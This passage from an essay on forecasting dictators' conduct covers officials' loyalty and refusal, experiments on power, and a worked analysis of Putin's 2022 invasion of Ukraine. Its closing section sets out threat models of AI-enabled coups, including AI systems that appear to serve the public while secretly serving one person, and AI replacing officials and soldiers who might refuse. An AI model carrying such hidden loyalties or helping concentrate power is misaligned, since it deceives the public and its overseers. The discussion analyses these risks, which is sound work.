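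Here is a simple version with invented numbers. Three in ten plotters are strong enough to win. A vizier who backs a winner gains 10, and one who backs a loser is caught and loses 20. A vizier who can't tell them apart would expect to gain 3 (30% of 10) and lose 14 (70% of 20) from betrayal, so he stays loyal. An able vizier recognises the strong plotters and backs only them, so he betrays the dictator three times in ten. The dictator could try to outbid the plotters by promising him more than 10, but no court can make the dictator keep the promise. Threats don't solve the problem either, because a fallen dictator can't punish anyone.

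The model implies that the least secure dictators will give up the most ability when they choose ministers, which may be why some frightened rulers achieve so little of what they announce. It also implies that a ruler who becomes more secure can appoint abler ministers, and may then carry out a programme, good or bad, that earlier looked like empty talk. Collective rule doesn't remove the tension between loyalty and ability. Su and Tao (2024) argue in *Meritocracy or Patronage* that even in China after Mao, leaders had to recruit followers through patronage networks to survive political struggles, although many scholars credit the country's growth to promotion on merit.

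Weak officials can be useful to a ruler in another way. The political scientists Adam Scharpf and Christian Gläßel studied all 4,287 officers who served in Argentina between 1975 and 1983, a period dominated by a military dictatorship that murdered thousands of its opponents. They found that the secret police, where the work was unpleasant and carried little prestige, attracted officers who had performed poorly and were stuck near the bottom of the hierarchy. These men faced discharge if they weren't promoted, and joining the secret police could save their careers.

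Their 2026 book extends the work to 15,000 Argentine officers and to cases such as Hitler's Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Banal but brutal* (2026), officers with stalled careers tend to do one of two things. Some take a "detour" through repressive units to prove their worth to the current ruler. Others try to "force" their way up by joining a coup, hoping the next ruler will reward them. A strict merit system does not protect against this, because the officers who lose out under it have to find another way to advance.

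The career records can show who volunteered for the work, but they can't rule out that the volunteers also believed in it. They therefore support a narrower claim than the university's, which is that career pressure, and not ideology, drives such officers. They also don't explain why the generals wanted a campaign of murder in the first place. The finding is useful to a forecaster because it suggests that a ruler doesn't need many fanatics and that a few hundred officers with poor prospects may be enough.

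### Stalling, leaking and refusing

Officials can also protect people from a ruler. The Chinese provincial leaders who sold grain back to peasants were still sending grain to Beijing at the time, and news of these sales mostly stayed within their provinces. They saved some lives without challenging Mao, but they also helped hide the famine from anyone who might have ended it.

Officials can do more by leaking a plan. In September 1943, the German diplomat Georg Duckwitz learned when the occupiers would round up Denmark's Jews, and he warned Danish politicians. More than 7,000 people escaped by boat to Sweden, and the Germans caught fewer than 500. Duckwitz had heard the date from his superior, Werner Best, who had proposed the deportation but may have been content to see it fail.

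One of the best-documented refusals also took place during the Holocaust. In August 1942, Germany asked Italy to hand over the Jews in the part of Croatia that Italian troops occupied. Mussolini wrote "nulla osta" ("no objection") on the request. *All or Nothing* (1990), by the historian Jonathan Steinberg, describes how Italian generals and diplomats then avoided handing them over. They insisted on checking who might have a claim to Italian citizenship, sent queries to Rome and put the Jews in camps under Italian guard. Later that year, they persuaded Mussolini to leave the Jews in those camps. Italy still hadn't handed them over when it surrendered in September 1943, and most of the roughly 3,000 survived the war.

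These officers were not generally humane. Their army burned villages and shot hostages while fighting Yugoslav partisans. They seem to have disliked the deportations and resented German interference, and some probably doubted that Germany would win. They also risked little, because Mussolini didn't care much about the matter and didn't usually shoot generals who stalled. A provincial leader under Mao or a police chief under Stalin had far more to fear.

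Refusal is most dangerous to a ruler when it comes from the army, as Ceaușescu discovered in 1989. A ruler who could use machines in place of soldiers and officials would not have to worry about it. But nobody should count on human officials to refuse. Many more passed on the order than resisted it as Duckwitz did, and we hear less about them.

### Telling the apparatus's effect from the ruler's intention

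The most useful records are dated and show who asked for what. With Order 00447, we can separate the killings that Moscow ordered at the start, those that regions requested and Moscow approved, and those that local police carried out without permission. Officials bear sole responsibility only for the last kind. They share responsibility for the second with the ruler, who makes the policy his own by approving one request after another. Such records are rare while a regime is in power, but promotions are usually public. If governors who exceed their targets keep getting promoted, the ruler either wants the excess or doesn't mind it.

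Comparing officials who had the same orders can also help. Forster and Greiser had the same instruction from Hitler, so the differences between their provinces came mostly from them, while the shared determination to be rid of Poles as a nation came from above. This comparison only works if the provinces are otherwise similar. In China, neighbouring provinces could have equally zealous leaders and very different death rates, because the same quota rule did more damage where planners had expected a large harvest.

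What happens after a ruler reverses a policy is probably the best test of how much depended on the ruler. Soviet police stopped the mass shootings within days of Stalin's decision to end them. In China, deaths fell sharply in 1961, once the government sent large amounts of grain to the countryside. In both cases officials had made the harm worse, but the ruler could have ended it much earlier. If officials continue a practice for months after a clear order to stop, it depends more on their own routines and interests.

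A ruler's later condemnation of officials is much weaker evidence, because rulers have good reason to blame subordinates once a policy has failed. Stalin blamed Ezhov, and the Chinese government blamed the famine on bad weather and corrupt local leaders, and let peasants punish some of those leaders. It matters more whether the ruler punished anyone for excess while the policy still seemed to be working.

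## Judging how long rule changes a ruler, with the 2022 invasion of Ukraine as a worked case

A judgement about a ruler can go out of date. Daniel Ortega helped to overthrow the Somoza dictatorship in Nicaragua in 1979, and decades later he was running a family dictatorship that closely resembled it. People often explain such careers by saying that power corrupts, but they may mean any of three things:

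- Selection: ruthless people are likelier than others to reach the top.
- Change: holding power alters how people think and behave.
- Entrapment: past crimes make it dangerous to leave office, so the ruler commits more crimes in order to stay.

These claims lead to different forecasts. If selection matters most, a ruler's conduct before taking office should show warning signs. If power changes people, a decent early record is little reassurance. If the ruler is trapped, a believable offer of safe retirement might end the abuses, but it wouldn't sway a ruler who simply enjoys power.

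How a country fares over time won't show whether long rule changes its ruler. Gilli and Li (2021) discuss the "dictator effect", the tendency of economic policy and institutions to get worse the longer a dictator stays. Change in the ruler and entrapment would both produce this pattern. So would selection, if a ruthless ruler behaved well only until it was safe to stop.

### Whether the ruthless rise

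The link between ruthlessness and leadership looks weak at first. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined studies of psychopathic traits, such as a lack of empathy and remorse, and found a correlation of only about 0.07 between having these traits and becoming a leader.

Small advantages can compound, however. Suppose 2% of the people entering politics are ruthless, and at each promotion a ruthless candidate is 1.5 times as likely to succeed as anyone else. After five promotions, about 13% of those remaining will be ruthless. The advantage is probably larger where rivals settle disputes by force. A ruler who refuses to kill disloyal generals may lose power to someone who is willing to, and anyone who takes over after several coups has either shown that willingness or learned from the coups that it helps.

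Nai and Toros (2020), in *The Peculiar Personality of Strongmen*, found that experts rated autocrats as more narcissistic, manipulative and psychopathic than other political leaders. But the experts were judging people already in politics, many of them in power, so the ratings can't show whether people with these traits are more likely to become autocrats (selection) or whether power changed them. Thorsen's finding that the most personalist dictators were also the most selfish has the same problem, although Thorsen attributes the pattern mainly to selection.

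### What experiments show about power

Experimenters can avoid selection by handing out power at random. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues gave business students in Switzerland control over other students' money. They used the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum and the others have to accept it. By default, a leader received 220 points and a follower 190, and the points were later converted into cash. The leader could instead give up 10 points to give the follower 20 more, or take 50 extra points and leave the follower with 60 fewer.

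Some leaders had three followers instead of one. Some had a fourth option, which gave the leader 150 extra points and took 180 from the followers in total. Each of the 162 leaders made one decision, and the table gives the estimated chance that a leader chose an option that raised the leader's own points but lowered the group's total.

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
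| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

In a second experiment, 168 leaders made 15 decisions each. Beforehand, participants said what a responsible leader would do, and only 3% named the selfish option. After five rounds, 72 randomly chosen leaders received two more followers, and after ten rounds they received the fourth option. Among leaders who had not named the selfish option as responsible, 47% of those with little power never acted selfishly in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those whose power had grown. More honest leaders began less selfishly, but their honesty did not keep them from becoming more selfish as their power increased. Power had a stronger effect on leaders with more testosterone.

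These results show that people use power when they get it, but not necessarily that power changes them. The fourth option tripled the profit from selfishness. With three followers, each lost only 20 points instead of 60 for the same 50-point gain, which may have seemed less cruel. A leader might respond to both without any change in character. Likewise, some of what looks like corruption in a ruler may come from aims the ruler already had and is now free to pursue.

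*Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), by Katherine DeCelles and others, found that the effect of power depends on moral identity, meaning how important it is to a person to be fair, caring or generous. In the experiment, described in Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts*, each of 102 undergraduates could take up to 10 points from a shared pool of 500. Taking more improved a student's chance of winning a $100 lottery, but the experimenters would cancel the lottery if the group took too many. Students who had just written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Among those who had written about a time when they felt powerful, students with a weak moral identity took 7.5 points and those with a strong one took about 5.5. A study of 173 working adults compared assertive people with passive ones and found a similar pattern in who admitted to cheating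 their employer.

Bendahan and colleagues found that honesty gave no such protection. The studies differed in the traits they measured and in the kind of power involved. The Swiss leaders controlled real money, whereas the undergraduates only remembered feeling powerful.

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the effects of remembered power. In a 2006 experiment, Adam Galinsky and co-authors asked people to draw an E on their foreheads. Those who had recalled having power were more likely to draw it so that it looked backwards to others, apparently because they ignored other people's point of view. *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, records that the Many Labs 3 project found no evidence of the effect. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1* (Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk, 2017) reports a trend in the predicted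 direction in only one of its samples. Lammers and co-authors suggest that the method depends on how easily people can recall an episode of power. That might explain the failures, but it would also make the original finding less general.

In *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, Zhu, He and Sun (2024) combined 106 results from 48 papers, covering 14,871 people, on how a temporary sense of power affects helping, giving and cooperating. They found no significant effect overall. Power made people behave 0.75 standard deviations better when others could see them. When nobody could, the estimate was 0.37 standard deviations worse, but the margin of error just included zero. These figures need caution because only ten results involved visible behaviour, and several entries in the list of studies give a negative effect with a margin of error entirely above zero.

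A much larger review, *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (*Psychological Bulletin*, 2025), covered 269,534 people and found that power goes with more attention to rewards and less inhibited behaviour. This is compatible with DeCelles's result, because less inhibited people may be kinder or crueller, depending on what they were holding back. But experiments in which people write an essay about power, or have it for an hour, can't show what being obeyed for twenty years does to a person.

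### How a ruler becomes trapped

A ruler may also get worse without any change in character. Basu (2023), in *The morphing of dictators*, shows how a leader can become a tyrant through a series of decisions that each seem reasonable. A meeting with Ortega in 2013 prompted Basu, an economist, to write it. The argument, which The Wire's *How Strong Leaders Morph Into Tyrants* reprints, runs as follows:

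1. In each term, the leader decides how ruthless to be in order to stay for another. Ruthlessness, e, runs from 0 to 1, and for simplicity it is also the chance of staying.
2. Another term is worth x to the leader, and leaving office is worth a smaller amount, y.
3. Ruthlessness causes remorse, r(e), which rises faster and faster as e increases.
4. Ruthless acts in this term reduce the value of leaving in the next, because a former ruler may face investigation, trial or prison.

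A leader who looks only one term ahead chooses e to maximise:

xe + y(1 − e) − r(e)

The best choice is the point where a little more ruthlessness adds as much remorse as it adds in expected benefit, or r′(e) = x − y. Suppose x is 8 and remorse is 10e². Then e = (8 − y) ÷ 20, and as leaving becomes less attractive, the leader grows more ruthless:

| Term | Value of leaving (y) | Ruthlessness chosen (e) |
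|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 10% |
| 2 | 2 | 30% |
| 3 | −2 | 50% |

The leader would have done better to leave at the start. In a three-term career, a leader who leaves quietly after the first term gets 6 in each of the other two. A little ruthlessness raises the expected value of the second term from 6 to 6.1, so a short-sighted leader chooses it. But it has a 10% chance of working, and if it does, leaving will be worth only 2 next time. The best the leader can then expect from the third term is 2.9 instead of 6. A 10% chance of losing 3.1 is an expected loss of 0.31, which is more than the 0.1 gained.

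Basu compares this mistake to procrastination. The economist George Akerlof once put off posting a parcel from India day after day, because going to the post office always seemed more of a nuisance that day than it would be the next. In the model, a leader who isn't wicked at first can still deteriorate, and a leader who feels no remorse will deteriorate too.

Basu claims only that rulers tend to get worse, and some have improved, as Rawlings did in Ghana. Larcom and colleagues built a similar model in which past wrongdoing encourages more, but in theirs an organised opposition can make a dictator behave better or worse. In Zimbabwe the opposition seems to have made matters worse. Mugabe's main opponent, Morgan Tsvangirai, thought the turning point came when Mugabe first lost a vote. The model also implies that dictators go wrong more easily when they have money to divert, such as foreign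 aid or income from natural resources.

If rulers are trapped, foreign governments could offer them a way out. Basu imagines the United States promising Kim Jong Un a castle on a Pacific island, then points out that people might become tyrants to get the castle. *What shall we do with the bad dictator?* argues that threatening to prosecute dictators discourages crimes but also means that worse people become dictators. The threat may even lead a dictator to commit more atrocities to make foreign governments desperate enough to grant an amnesty. Basu prefers term limits, which leave less time for crimes to accumulate.

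### Degenerate autocracy

Fear of losing office also affects whom a ruler listens to. Egorov and Sonin's *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (2026) describes a "degenerate autocracy" in which repression and bad decisions reinforce each other.

In their model, whoever wins a struggle for power decides whether to execute the loser. An execution removes a rival, but it also gives the ruler a reputation for killing. The next winner then has good reason to kill this ruler, who might otherwise return and do the same again. Losing office now means death, so the ruler cares more about loyalty and less about competence when choosing advisers. The ruler weighs two costs:

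expected cost = chance of losing power × cost of losing it + chance of taking precautions × cost of precautions

In this example, which uses invented numbers, precautions cost 30. An able adviser, like the able vizier described earlier, is more likely to betray the ruler, but a less able one raises more false alarms.

| Adviser | Chance of losing power | Chance of taking precautions | Expected cost if losing power costs 100 | Expected cost if it costs 200 |
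|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able | 9% | 33% | 18.9 | 27.9 |
| Loyal but less able | 7% | 42% | 19.6 | 26.6 |

A ruler who could retire after a defeat would choose the able adviser. One who expects execution would choose the loyal one.

Rulers don't always get caught in this cycle. If they expect their successors to spare them, they may spare their own rivals and appoint abler people. In nineteenth-century Mexico, 17 of the 54 leaders held office more than once, so leaders often survived losing power. The cycle can also end when a repressive leader dies of natural causes.

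The model explains poor advice better than it explains disastrous wars. In the example, the loyal adviser makes the ruler safer but unnecessarily cautious, not reckless. Egorov and Sonin add that advisers picked for loyalty will also give bad advice when the ruler's survival is not directly at stake and nobody is thinking of betrayal. They cite Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait and the Argentine junta's invasion of the Falkland Islands as similar blunders. This claim is plausible, but it is not part of the formal model, so the case of Ukraine has to be judged on its own evidence.

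### Who could have stopped Putin

Vladimir Putin had dominated Russian politics for 22 years when he ordered the full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Three days earlier, state television had shown him asking the members of his Security Council, one by one, whether Russia should recognise two breakaway regions of eastern Ukraine as independent. When Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, hesitated, Putin told him to speak plainly. Nobody on screen opposed him. The Financial Times later reported that even the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, learned of the invasion only hours before it began.

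At least one insider, Dmitry Kozak, reportedly opposed the war. He had worked with Putin since the 1990s, and he kept his Kremlin post until September 2025 despite his opposition. Putin could apparently tolerate his dissent because Kozak had no power to stop him. By Svolik's standard, Putin was an established autocrat, or very close to one.

Abroad, Western governments threatened sanctions, but Joe Biden had ruled out sending American troops to fight. That left Ukraine's army as the main constraint, and Putin badly underestimated it. He sent fewer than 200,000 soldiers into a country of about 40 million people, and some of the first columns heading for Kyiv included riot police. This looks like a plan for occupying a country whose government had already collapsed.

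The evidence on what constrained Putin favours explanations centred on him. There is little sign that the army or any ministry pushed him into the war, and many soldiers thought they were on an exercise until shortly before they crossed the border.

### Whether he needed a war to survive

Without ideological beliefs, Putin would have had little obvious need to invade. The authorities had jailed his best-known opponent, Alexei Navalny, in 2021, and a constitutional change in 2020 allowed Putin to stay in office until 2036. Oil and gas were bringing in plenty of money. According to Egorov and Sonin, most analysts who reasoned from costs and benefits thought he was bluffing.

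Self-preservation could still explain the invasion. Robert Person and Michael McFaul argued in *What Putin Fears Most* (2022) that the real threat to Putin was a democratic Ukraine, because its success might inspire Russians to demand the same. Mass protests had shaken Belarus in 2020 and Kazakhstan in January 2022, so he had recent reminders of how quickly an autocrat could get into trouble. He might also have expected a victory to make him more popular. The annexation of Crimea in 2014 had pushed his approval rating above 80%, and the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, recorded another rise from 69% in January 2022 to 83% in March.

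A quick and easy war might therefore have made Putin safer, but the war he got did not. Almost a million Russians left the country in the war's first two years, and in June 2023 the Wagner mercenary group, which had been fighting for him in Ukraine, marched towards Moscow before its leader called off the mutiny. So the survival explanation depends heavily on what Putin expected, and it makes much more sense if he was badly informed.

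### Whether he believed what he wrote

In July 2021, Putin published a long essay, *On the Historical Unity of Russians and Ukrainians*. He argued that the two were one people, that modern Ukraine was a product of the Soviet era, and that it could be truly sovereign only in partnership with Russia. Russia's defence ministry had soldiers study the essay, and it could have been preparation for a war he wanted for other reasons, so on its own it is weak evidence that he believed what he wrote.

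Putin's earlier statements make it stronger evidence. American records released in December 2025 show that in April 2008 he privately told George W. Bush that Ukraine was an artificial country. That was almost fourteen years before the invasion, so he hadn't made up the idea to justify it. But he was trying to talk Bush out of admitting Ukraine to NATO, the Western military alliance, and warned that this would cause lasting conflict, so he had a reason to make Ukraine sound fragile whatever he believed.

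The same conversation supports the political scientist John Mearsheimer's argument that Putin invaded mainly to keep NATO out of Ukraine, not to rebuild an empire. On this view, he was protecting Russia's security rather than his own office or a doctrine about the Ukrainian nation. In December 2021, Russia demanded a guarantee that Ukraine would never join NATO. But it also demanded that NATO withdraw allied troops from eastern Europe, which NATO was almost certain to refuse, so critics regard the whole list of demands as a pretext.

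Putin's later conduct fits Mearsheimer's account less well:

- Reuters reported in September 2022 that Kozak had negotiated a provisional deal to keep Ukraine out of NATO around the start of the war, and that Putin rejected it. The Kremlin denied the report.
- When Finland joined NATO in 2023 and more than doubled the alliance's land border with Russia, Putin responded mildly. Mearsheimer's defenders reply that Ukraine matters far more to Russia's security.
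- In September 2022, he declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia, including cities that his army didn't hold. This made a compromise much harder.
- In 2025, Donald Trump ruled out NATO membership for Ukraine, but Putin still demanded land that Russia had failed to capture. That June he said that Russians and Ukrainians were one people and that in this sense "all of Ukraine is ours".

Fiona Hill and Angela Stent, who have both advised the American government on Russia, argued in *The World Putin Wants* (2022) that Putin hoped to restore Russia's dominance over lands it once ruled. Blinova, a political scientist at the University of Delaware, thinks he wants "historical immortality", to be remembered as one of Russia's great leaders. In June 2022 he compared himself to Peter the Great, who he said had taken back Russian land. A ruler who wants glory may risk his office for a cause, but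 mainly because of what it will do for his reputation, so he isn't quite a believer or an office-seeker. He may also grow less patient as he ages, and Putin was 69 when he invaded Ukraine.

Thorsen's tests are easy to misapply here. Many officials and businessmen lost their foreign property because of Putin's war, and when a ruler harms his own winning coalition for a doctrine, that is normally strong evidence that he believes it. But if Putin expected to win in a few days, he didn't knowingly choose that harm. Reports of his enormous wealth count only slightly against belief. His words and his refusal of possible deals make it likely that he believed at least part of the essay, but they don't show that belief alone would have led him to invade.

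### What the security services told him

The FSB, Russia's main security service, was responsible for much of the intelligence on Ukraine. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that the FSB had polls showing that many Ukrainians would resist, but still gave the Kremlin optimistic assessments. This fits the theory of degenerate autocracy well. Egorov and Sonin add that Putin had come to rely more on old personal connections than on professional officials, and had given senior government posts to as many as seven former bodyguards.

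But better information was available. Three weeks before the invasion, Mikhail Khodaryonok, a retired colonel, predicted in the Russian press that Ukrainians would fight hard and that Russia would not win quickly. According to Egorov and Sonin, Putin ignored both public and private advice from military and foreign affairs experts unless it fully supported the war. If so, he was partly to blame for what his spies got wrong, because he had created the conditions in which his officials told him what he wanted to hear.

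The treatment of Sergei Beseda, who ran the FSB branch that dealt with Ukraine, supports the same conclusion. Russian journalists reported his arrest in March 2022, but by March 2025 he was representing Russia in talks with American officials. Putin apparently found the failure forgivable, which would be odd if he thought Beseda had tricked him into a disastrous war.

Poor advice also can't explain the whole mistake. American intelligence agencies had learned of the invasion plan and warned the world about it. American officials had no reason to flatter Putin, yet they too overestimated his army and thought Kyiv might fall within days.

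### Whether long rule changed him

Putin's early record gives some support to selection. His forces flattened much of Grozny, the capital of Chechnya, in the winter of 1999–2000, when he had been in charge for only a few months. A forecaster could have known from the start that he would accept huge civilian losses.

His stated view of Ukraine did change, however. In 2002 he said that Ukraine's relationship with NATO was a matter for Ukraine and NATO, but by 2008 he was threatening conflict over it. He may have changed his mind, or he may have held the same view all along and waited until Russia was richer and his own position stronger. Many observers also think his isolation during the COVID pandemic, when he met few people and read a lot of history, hardened his ideas. That would count as change, but the evidence is mostly accounts from people around the Kremlin.

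Entrapment explains why Putin has continued the war better than it explains why he started it. Basu includes him among the leaders who must fear leaving office, and in December 2020 Putin signed a law giving former presidents lifelong immunity from prosecution. The law suggests that he had thought about the danger, though a successor could repeal it. But he could have stayed in office without invading Ukraine, and the invasion made leaving far riskier. In March 2023, the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for his arrest over the deportation of Ukrainian children. He also may not survive admitting that so many Russians he sent to war died for nothing.

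Putin's persistence is hard to interpret because he might keep fighting either because Ukraine matters more to him than the losses or because he is afraid to stop. The main unanswered question is what he would have done in February 2022 if his advisers had told him that the war would last for years. Bad information was decisive if he would not have invaded after hearing this. If he would have gone ahead anyway, better advisers might only have improved his plan. The records that could settle this, such as the FSB's reports and records of his private conversations that winter, are still in Moscow.

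## Working out which constraints advanced AI removes

Putin needed other people at every stage of the war in Ukraine. Intelligence officers reported on the country, soldiers crossed the border, and workers and companies paid for the war through taxes. Rulers have always had to allow for the chance that such people will refuse. Advanced AI could do much of their work. How far it would free a ruler depends on which of the people who might stop the ruler would still be needed. So far, AI mostly helps rulers watch people, and replacing them would usually take far more capable systems.

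### Watching officials

In *The AI Autocrat* (2026), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that AI lets autocrats avoid choosing between loyal officials and able ones, either by watching officials more closely or by doing without them. If software could detect signs of betrayal in an able vizier's meetings or spending, the ruler could employ him with less risk.

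China has tried this kind of monitoring, though to catch corruption rather than plots. A system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases to find signs of embezzlement and nepotism. Chen reported in *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off* that it had helped catch 8,721 officials, although the government had restricted it to 30 counties and cities. The officials it monitored objected, and local governments began to roll it back in 2019.

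Local officials could apparently end a local experiment, but they had much less chance of stopping a campaign that the top leader wanted. In January 2025, Xi Jinping called for better tools against corruption, and about a year later eight national agencies issued guidelines on using AI to look for rigged bids in public tenders. The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* describes the case of Feng Jiang, who managed state assets in Zhejiang province. Investigators detained Feng after an AI system flagged several tenders, and a court sentenced Feng to two and a half years.

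Corruption is also easier to detect than disloyalty, because bribes and inflated contracts leave traces in bank and property records. The Italian officers who kept Jews out of German hands in 1942 left records that looked like ordinary paperwork, though a system that compared their delays with the usual time for similar requests might have exposed them. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that civil servants can resist abuses of power because politicians can't fully observe what they think or do, and that AI is closing this gap by combining records that used to sit in separate systems. If so, stalling and leaking will become dangerous first, because they depend on secrecy in a way that open refusal does not.

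Officially, people still check the results. An official in a province that kept Zero Trust told reporters that humans always made the final decision, according to Futurism's *Did it work too well?*, and one of the system's researchers admitted that it was poor at explaining its conclusions. Such checks may achieve little. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six surveillance, policing and military systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They found that human oversight can become meaningless when the people using a system don't follow the rules for checking it. They also found the same weaknesses in democracies and autocracies, in different combinations, although they had expected the two to differ greatly.

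### Replacing officials, and the engineers who remain

In March 2022, Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at Russia's Channel One, ran onto the set of the evening news with a sign telling viewers not to believe the propaganda. Two and a half years later, Margarita Simonyan, who runs the state network RT, said that a growing number of its presenters were not real people. She later pointed out that they need no salary and won't get arrested. Such presenters also can't protest on air as Ovsyannikova did.

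Some governments have much bigger plans. Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials, or slightly more. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of the federal government's operations within two years. These are only targets, and a ministry could automate half of its operations by handing forms and licences to AI while leaving every sensitive decision to the same people.

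Gunitsky and Schneier doubt that automation would free a ruler from depending on people. Somebody has to build, maintain and retrain the systems, and the work is too technical for the ruler to judge. They call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Rome's emperors and sometimes chose them. An engineer could influence which threats the ruler hears about, or delay a warning by a few hours during a mutiny, without anyone in the palace noticing.

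When computer specialists began leaving Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, the government exempted many of them from conscription, gave their firms tax breaks and subsidised their mortgages. These concessions show that the regime found them hard to replace, but not that they had any political power, because banks and telephone companies needed them too.

Selectorate theory lends the argument some support, because even a small coalition can be expensive to keep loyal. Under the simplified formula, a ruler with 100 essential supporters and 10,000 people who could take their places must spend about 20% of revenue on loyalty. If automation leaves the ruler dependent on just 20 engineers, but only 40 people in the country can do the job, the share rises to 33%, because the engineers know that a new ruler would probably need them too.

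But this holds only while AI can't do the engineers' work. Gunitsky and Schneier think AI systems won't run themselves in the foreseeable future, and Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, also reject the idea that human-level AI will bring about a bureaucracy without humans. If they are wrong and AI can maintain and retrain itself, the engineers lose their leverage and the ruler depends on the system alone.

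### Allies and soldiers

Most rulers who lose power by force lose it to insiders, so automation matters most where it affects a coup. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize a state, including an established democracy. They identify three risk factors:

- Leaders of governments, armies or AI companies could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them.
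- Someone, most likely at the top of an AI company, could build systems that seem to serve the public but secretly serve one person.
- A few people could have sole access to AI that far surpasses human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons design and hacking.

With loyal AI systems, a plotter would not need to win over officers and officials, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plot. If the systems' loyalty were secret, institutions might install them without realising that they served the plotter. A plotter with sole access to advanced AI would have help that no opponent could match. After a successful coup, the new ruler could use AI to replace even the allies who had taken part in it.

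All three dangers require AI far more capable than any that existed when the report appeared in April 2025. The first two also require governments and armies to put AI in important positions. This has begun in a limited way. The American military's Maven system combines drone footage, satellite images and other intelligence and suggests targets. According to Savage Minds' *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here*, a handful of operators can now do in seconds what took thousands of people two decades ago, and Maven's output rose to more than 5,000 targets a day during the 2026 war with Iran. Maven isn't fully autonomous. A commander needs far fewer analysts, who might have objected to a target, but still needs many other people to fight a war.

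Adding one term to the simplified selectorate formula shows why automating an army would free a ruler more than automating an economy. Let p be the chance that supporters who defect can actually put a challenger in power. The original formula assumes that they always can. If failed defectors simply get nothing, the smallest payment that keeps supporters loyal is:

m = p(1 − d)R ÷ (1 − pdW/S)

With the same figures as before (d = 0.8 and W/S = 0.01), the price falls almost in step with p:

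| Chance that defectors could replace the ruler (p) | Share of revenue paid to supporters |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 10% | 2% |
| 0% | 0% |

More revenue, by contrast, would not free the ruler from having to keep the generals happy. If automation made the state ten times richer and p stayed at 100%, the ruler would have far more left over, but the supporters' price would also rise tenfold because a challenger could promise them ten times as much. If the ruler's own machines guard the capital, a general who defects has little to offer a challenger, and the ruler has little reason to pay him. The last row is the limiting case of unchecked power, at least with respect to allies.

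### Taxpayers and workers

Olson's stationary bandit protects people because they produce his revenue. Suppose a ruler owns machines that bring in 1,000 a year whatever happens to the population. People still produce 100 when untaxed and less as taxes rise. The best tax rate is still 50%, which brings in 25, so the ruler has no new reason to tax them more. But their taxes are now about 2% of the ruler's income, so a policy that ruined them would cost the ruler little.

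The incentives change more if machines also take over the work that people used to sell. Imagine a health service that costs 10 and raises what people produce by half. If people would produce 100 when untaxed, the service raises the most the ruler can collect from 25 to 37.5, so even a selfish ruler pays for it. If competition from machines has cut that untaxed output to 20, the service raises revenue only from 5 to 7.5, and the ruler gains by closing it. The ruler would still maintain the ports and power stations that the machines use. And if the land and electricity that people use could earn 8 in the machine economy, a selfish ruler would gain by taking them, since these people pay only 5 in tax. Olson's bandit is restrained by expecting to rule for longer, but that expectation wouldn't protect these people, because the ruler would lose money every year by leaving them the land and electricity.

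Forethought also expects strikes to lose much of their force if AI can replace the strikers. That would weaken unions, which get much of their strength from strikes. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* cites the political scientist Eva Bellin's comparison of Tunisia and Egypt after the 2011 Arab Spring uprisings. Tunisia had a large, independent trade union that could press the new government to become democratic, while in Egypt earlier rulers had repressed or bought off such groups.

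In these examples the ruler owns the machines. If private companies own them, the state still has taxpayers, but they are a few large firms instead of millions of workers. Those firms could coordinate more easily than workers and might bargain hard over taxes, but they would have less reason to bargain for the rest of the population.

Oil states come closest to a real test, because a government can fund itself from a few wells and foreign engineers without much help from its people. Many scholars believe that oil money keeps dictators in power, an idea known as the "resource curse". This fits Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's finding that threatened governments with unearned income tend to cut public goods. But Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, compared countries with their own past instead of with one another, using data back to 1800, and found no general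 tendency for oil and minerals to make countries less democratic. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalyzed the same data and found that oil did hinder democracy after about 1980. Foreign companies had kept most of the profits before the 1970s, and oil helped dictators much more once governments had taken over the industry. By the same logic, if the profits from automation went to AI companies abroad, a country could automate its economy without freeing its ruler from constraints.

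Oil rulers who don't need their people's work may still fear a revolt. In early 2011, as revolts spread through the Arab world, Saudi Arabia's King Abdullah announced about $130 billion in spending on housing, jobs and benefits. Equatorial Guinea has also earned a great deal from oil, but its ruling family has kept much of the money and most people have stayed poor. So rulers who don't depend on taxes don't all behave alike, and fear of a revolt can replace the need for tax revenue as a reason to share. Oil leaves that fear in place because an oil state still needs human police to put down a revolt. Advanced AI could weaken both the fear and the need for tax revenue.

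### Honest reports and flattering models

A ruler who relies less on officials might also be misled by them less often. Mao's planners learned about the 1958 harvest from people with reason to exaggerate it. Satellite images and software could have estimated the crop in Henan without relying on local reports. Measuring grain, traffic or factory output this way would be a real improvement, and it doesn't require very advanced AI.

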